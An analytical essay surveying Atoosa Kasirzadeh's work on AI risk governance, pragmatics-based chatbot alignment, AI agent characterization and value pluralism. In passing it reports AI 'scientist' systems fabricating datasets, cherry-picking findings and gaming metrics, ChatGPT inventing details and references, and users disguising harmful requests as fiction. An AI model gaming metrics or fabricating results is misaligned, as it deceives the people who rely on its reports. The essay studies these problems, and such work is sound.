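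She had been more forthcoming with the same readers eight months earlier. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the policies under which AI companies promise stricter precautions as their models become more capable. It concentrates on the first version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. A company cannot observe catastrophic risk directly, so it infers the risk from evidence such as a model's answers to questions about biological weapons, and then assigns the model a safety level. Kasirzadeh asked whether the levels track the risk and whether different assessors would give a model the same level.

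Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe as devastation, such as thousands of deaths, "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh objected that this would exclude catastrophes that no single model directly causes. In her view, several models could be dangerous together even if each passed its own test, and widespread automation could produce "accumulative catastrophic risks" without any single dangerous system. AI could also contribute indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race or slowly eroding trust in democratic institutions.

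Her other complaints were about the measuring itself:

- The highest safety levels had no fixed definition, whereas the biosafety levels that inspired them stop at four.
- Nobody had justified the thresholds for deaths or financial damage, so a company could argue for whichever number suited it.
- Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, cannot cover every way people might use it.
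- Nothing held a developer to account for rating a dangerous model too low.

She suggested tying developers' financial obligations to the accuracy of their ratings. For the higher levels, she considered requiring developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before deploying or enlarging it, even if this slowed them down considerably. She also wanted companies to revise their frameworks with a wider range of experts, add frameworks for the risks not yet covered, and operate them all within binding regulation.

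This article is in some ways tougher than the 2025 one, which recommends attack testing and red-teaming tools without repeating her warnings about them. This article also weakens her later claim that measurable standards would reduce empty compliance, because a company that can negotiate the threshold can meet the standard and still be dangerous.

In her 2025 interview with Carnegie Mellon University, she brings the two strands together. She says her work on risk governance draws on established practice in fields like aviation safety, and that she is exploring "when accumulating minor risks become systemic", though she doesn't answer that question there. Her broadcast comments on regulation are harder to assess. On 31 March 2023 she appeared on Al Jazeera English's *Inside Story* with Gary Marcus and Ramesh Srinivasan to discuss an open letter that urged a pause in the development of powerful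 AI. The University of Edinburgh's *How much of a threat is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) gives the subject and the guests but none of her remarks, and Kasirzadeh's website gives only the title of another episode, "Can regulating AI suppress innovation".

Her fullest answer to the question she raised at Carnegie Mellon is in her paper with the legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Lilian Edwards. Hacker and colleagues start from finance, where a systemic risk threatens the whole system and not just one bank. They look for four features in an AI risk: wide damage, collective harm greater than the sum of individual injuries, possible irreversibility, and connections through which a failure can spread. A failure might begin in one model that hundreds of services rely on, or in several models that share a weakness because they were trained on similar data. It might also arise when a platform amplifies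 a model's output, or when a police force or bank builds a model into its decisions.

They criticise the AI Act because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training. For example, hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, could damage trust in shared sources of information if they spread on a large scale. But more advanced models tend to hallucinate less, so this risk is hard to describe as specific to them. A model can also lose its systemic status when a better one comes out, even though people go on using it as before. They want the EU to stop limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models and to drop the requirement that such a risk affect the European market. Lawmakers could still limit the heaviest duties to certain companies for practical reasons, as long as they did not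 pretend that other models were harmless.

This proposal is more precise than anything in the Tech Policy Press article, and it covers interactions, which tests of individual systems tend to miss. Its weakness is that it sets no thresholds for the four features. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and conclude that all three can be systemic. They exclude isolated errors, even serious ones, such as ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man was involved in the murder of children. A regulator would still have to decide how many such errors make the problem systemic.

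## What does she say in public about aligning AI with human values?

Kasirzadeh's public discussion of how AI systems should behave has mostly concerned chatbots. In *109*, an episode of the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions from 30 May 2023, she and the host, John Danaher, discussed aligning language models such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and how old ideas from the philosophy of language could help. The episode notes don't include her answers, but they link to the paper behind the conversation, which sets out the argument in full.

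Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that good communication depends on the kind of conversation and its purpose, so no single list of values can fit every use of a chatbot. Kasirzadeh wrote significant parts of the paper at Google DeepMind, where Iason Gabriel works. At the time, most alignment work on chatbots tried to remove harms one at a time, such as hateful language or stereotypes. They think this is useful but insufficient, because a chatbot with no known faults might still be poor to talk to, and because it is hard to judge whether one is biased or untruthful without some idea of what good speech would be.

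### What makes a conversation go well

The paper relies on pragmatics, the study of how context contributes to meaning. In one example, a person who feels bad about politics in the Middle East asks a chatbot what to do, and it suggests doing whatever makes them feel better. Taken literally, this includes bullying colleagues. Most people would understand it to mean something like talking to a friend, because they bring assumptions to the conversation that are not in the sentence.

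One part of pragmatics, speech act theory, sorts utterances by what a speaker does with them, and each kind succeeds or fails in its own way:

- A statement should match the facts.
- Advice should suit the listener's ends, and those ends should be worth pursuing.
- A promise commits the speaker to doing something, so the speaker has to keep it.
- A declaration, such as a declaration of war, works only if the speaker has the authority to make it.
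- An expression of feeling presupposes a speaker who has feelings.

Accuracy therefore can't be the only measure of a chatbot's speech. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also concluded that chatbots should usually avoid making promises, expressing feelings or issuing declarations, because the chatbots of 2022 often had no lasting memory of what they had promised and no authority to declare anything, and it was doubtful that they had feelings to express. They allowed exceptions, such as a therapy chatbot saying it was sorry to hear something, if this helped the patient and the patient knew what kind of system it was.

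The other main idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw conversation as cooperation towards a shared goal. He thought good speakers follow four maxims: give as much information as the goal requires and not much more, say only what is true and supported by evidence, stay relevant, and be clear. These maxims apply very widely, but what they require depends on the setting. A journal article, for example, needs a level of detail that would be too much for a school textbook. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore add what they call discursive ideals, standards that follow from the purpose of a particular kind of conversation, and sketch them for science, democratic debate and storytelling.

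### One question in three conversations

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Would a nuclear power station be safe for our town?"

A science tutor should help the person understand the evidence by giving accident rates and radiation doses, saying how uncertain they are, and keeping findings apart from opinions. It should also explain that "safe" is partly a value judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel borrow an example about toxic chemicals from the philosopher Heather Douglas. If scientists demand a great deal of evidence before calling a chemical toxic, they will rarely condemn a harmless one, which benefits producers, but they will more often pass a dangerous one, which harms consumers. For both chemicals and reactors, how much evidence is enough depends on which mistake would be worse.

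A civic debate is meant to help people who disagree go on living and deciding things together. The figures still matter, but so do residents' fears and their ideas about what sort of town they want. A chatbot that moderates the debate should show every participant equal respect and encourage people to explain their reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the chatbot itself has no right to free speech and that nobody has to tolerate opinions it appears to hold.

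When a chatbot writes fiction, originality matters more than accuracy, and a character's promises don't commit the chatbot to anything. For example, a mayor in the story can swear that a reactor will never explode, and it can then explode in the first chapter.

Difficulties start when a conversation moves from one domain to another. The novelist may ask whether the explosion is physically plausible, and the chatbot should then answer as the tutor would. A satire about the town council is both creative and political, and may work because it is rude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that real conversations cross these boundaries and call their three domains a simplification. But crossing them is normal for a general-purpose chatbot, and users can exploit this by disguising a harmful request as fiction. The paper mentions *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game whose model sometimes generated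 sexual stories about children. Some limits have to apply in every kind of conversation, and they can't be derived from the purpose of storytelling.

Civility raises a similar problem, because good manners in a caste-based or patriarchal society may require some people to abase themselves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sensibly want chatbots to follow conventions of civility that express genuine respect, but they can identify these conventions only because they already believe people are equals. The way a society talks can't justify that belief, so their account of conversation needs a moral theory it doesn't contain.

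### Versions for other readers

*In conversation with AI* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022), the short version on DeepMind's blog, came out on 6 September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It keeps Grice's maxims, the three domains and the conclusion that there is "no one-size-fits-all account" of alignment. It leaves out speech act theory, and with it the reasons for a chatbot to be careful about promises and feelings. It also omits the role of value judgements in science and the warning that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had considered only English. The post is easier to read than the full version, but it makes the domains look tidier than they are.

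The blog post adds the example of a scientific assistant, which should check the facts before saying that Proxima Centauri, 4.246 light years away, is the closest star to Earth. Taken literally, the sentence is false, because the Sun is much closer. Readers accept it because they silently add "apart from the Sun". This illustrates well why context matters, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the example to make a simpler point about accuracy.

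Kasirzadeh (2023) was more sceptical in *ChatGPT, Large Language Technologies, and the Bumpy Road of Benefiting Humanity*, published on the philosophy site Daily Nous on 16 March 2023. She asked ChatGPT to summarise two events that, as far as she could tell, had never happened: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreeing in 2018 with the linguist Emily Bender that humans are not "stochastic parrots", and the philosopher David Chalmers addressing the United Nations in 2019 about the dangers of virtual reality. ChatGPT summarised both. It also gave references for Chalmers's speech, but one link led to an unrelated paper and another to a missing page.

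These examples fit the theory very well. Each request assumed something false, which a cooperative speaker would have corrected. ChatGPT accepted the false assumption and invented details, which would have been fine if she had asked for a short story. She doesn't connect the examples to the theory, and she mentions the paper with Gabriel only in a footnote. The errors she reports come from ChatGPT in early 2023 and are weak evidence about later models.

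In her Daily Nous piece, Kasirzadeh mainly criticises OpenAI's ambition to build AI that benefits all of humanity. She thinks this promise is empty without a better understanding of what "humanity" means in a very unequal world. Values also conflict. A chatbot can't be both as helpful and as harmless as possible, so somebody has to choose a balance, and she asks whose values should decide it and on what legitimate grounds. The paper raises the same issue near its end, but it is central to the Daily Nous piece. She is not hostile to the technology, and mentions using ChatGPT to write simple code and emails and to find unusual presents for her parents.

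In *The socio-ethical challenges of generative AI*, written for the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Kasirzadeh (2023) discusses the social harms of generative AI without using the conversational account. Image generators were trained on artists' work, often under copyright, and she describes the result as "laundering the outputs of human creativity at scale". She asks whether the artists will ever be compensated, and worries that convincing false content will deepen political polarisation and distrust of legitimate governments.

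The article shows that the paper's ideal of storytelling leaves out how artists are treated. Grice's maxims concern the people taking part in a conversation, and the artists are not among them. A chatbot could be original, surprising and a pleasure to write with even if its developer had treated the artists unfairly.

### When AI systems act

The same limitation is more serious for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent that books holidays could describe a flight truthfully, clearly and politely, and then buy it with money the user needed for rent. Norms of conversation apply to how the agent describes the flight but don't settle whether it should buy the ticket.

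*Normative alignment*, the abstract of an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that rules about what a generative model must not do often fail in open-ended environments, so agents need positive goals and values that depend on context. This agrees with two of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's main points, that removing harms is not enough and that context matters, but applies them more broadly, to what agents do.

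Their 2022 paper has the beginnings of a reply, because promising and authorising are already actions. An agent with memory and access to a bank account can keep a promise to pay a bill, and its user can give it the authority to approve a purchase. This weakens the old reasons for avoiding such utterances, and the theory offers a way to assess them by checking whether the agent kept its promise and had the authority. But the theory gives no way to decide which promises an agent should make.

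Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn to agents directly. They describe an agent by four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far it can act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity covers the number of steps and subgoals it can manage and the trade-offs between them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. Their four examples are old systems now, but the differences are still instructive:

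| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The difference between AI systems that talk and those that act is clearest in their efficacy. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that makes trades worth millions of dollars. A developer can turn the first into the second by connecting the same model to new tools, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regular reassessment of agents as companies deploy them.

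Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend more oversight as an AI agent's autonomy increases. A simple agent would be reviewed periodically, while a highly autonomous one would be monitored continuously, with a way to override it. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are very limited and it is robustly aligned. Complex goals also make alignment harder to check. Evaluators can compare an AI summary with a human-written one, but they can't easily do that with a long plan that balances competing values. For such cases, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest evaluation in several layers and techniques that make a model's internal reasoning easier to inspect.

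This answers about half of the objection. It explains why a capable agent needs controls that a chatbot might not, and which properties should determine those controls, but not what the agent should aim at. Two agents could have identical profiles even if one served its user well and the other cheated him. The paper has "alignment" in its title, but it covers how to check for alignment more than what alignment consists of.

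The efficacy scale also lacks a category for digital action. It distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones where an AI system affects the world only through people, and physical ones where it handles tangible objects. An agent that transfers money or deletes a company's files fits none of these, because it needs no human help and touches nothing tangible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the mediated category and mention its computer operations as a more direct kind of influence. They accept that the scale needs refinement and suggest adding factors such as speed and reversibility, but a digital category would help more, because agents built on language models mostly act digitally.

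Kasirzadeh comes closer to answering the rest of the objection in her interview with Schmidt Sciences, where she discusses "AI scientist" systems that automate research. She and her colleagues found that such systems fabricated datasets, picked out favourable findings and gamed their performance metrics. She concludes that an AI scientist must follow the social norms and practices of science as well as meet technical targets. This extends the 2022 ideal of scientific conversation, which covered how a system reports evidence, to how the system produces that evidence. The approach should also work in medicine or accounting, which have their own rules of professional conduct. It is less useful for a general personal assistant, whose work has no comparable rules.

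### Whose values?

Kasirzadeh has also asked how AI systems should deal with people who hold different values. In *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), a talk published that October, she discusses research on how to bring many people's perspectives into alignment, under names such as collective, democratic or pluralistic alignment. She observes that this research shows little concern for safety. The two subjects are hard to separate for agents, because a wide consultation might establish what people want an agent to do, but not that the agent will do it or that anyone can stop it if it doesn't.

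In a 2024 workshop paper, *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh proposes "value cards" for tracking pluralistic alignment in both single systems and groups of interacting agents. By including groups, she goes well beyond the two-party conversation of 2022. Somebody would still have to choose the values, though a card could make that choice easier to see and criticise.

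In the Schmidt Sciences interview she concedes that this problem remains unsolved, and that even chatbots have no robust methods for handling conflicts between values. She also explains Grice's maxim of manner as courtesy, although in the paper it means clarity. This conflates the two, since a very clear answer can be rude, but it lets her point out that in some cultures an indirect answer expresses a relationship better than a blunt one. This point begins to address the paper's narrow focus on English.

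She has some evidence that language and culture matter in practice. With colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face and the University of Amsterdam, she built a multilingual set of prompts on topics like immigration, disability and LGBTQ+ rights, and compared models from different regions. Qwen, from a Chinese company, refused to answer four times as often as Mistral, from a French one. A model might also agree with a statement in English but disagree with it in Turkish. She attributes the refusals partly to developers' values and decisions, which means companies are already choosing whose values their models follow, whether or not they have a legitimate way to do so.
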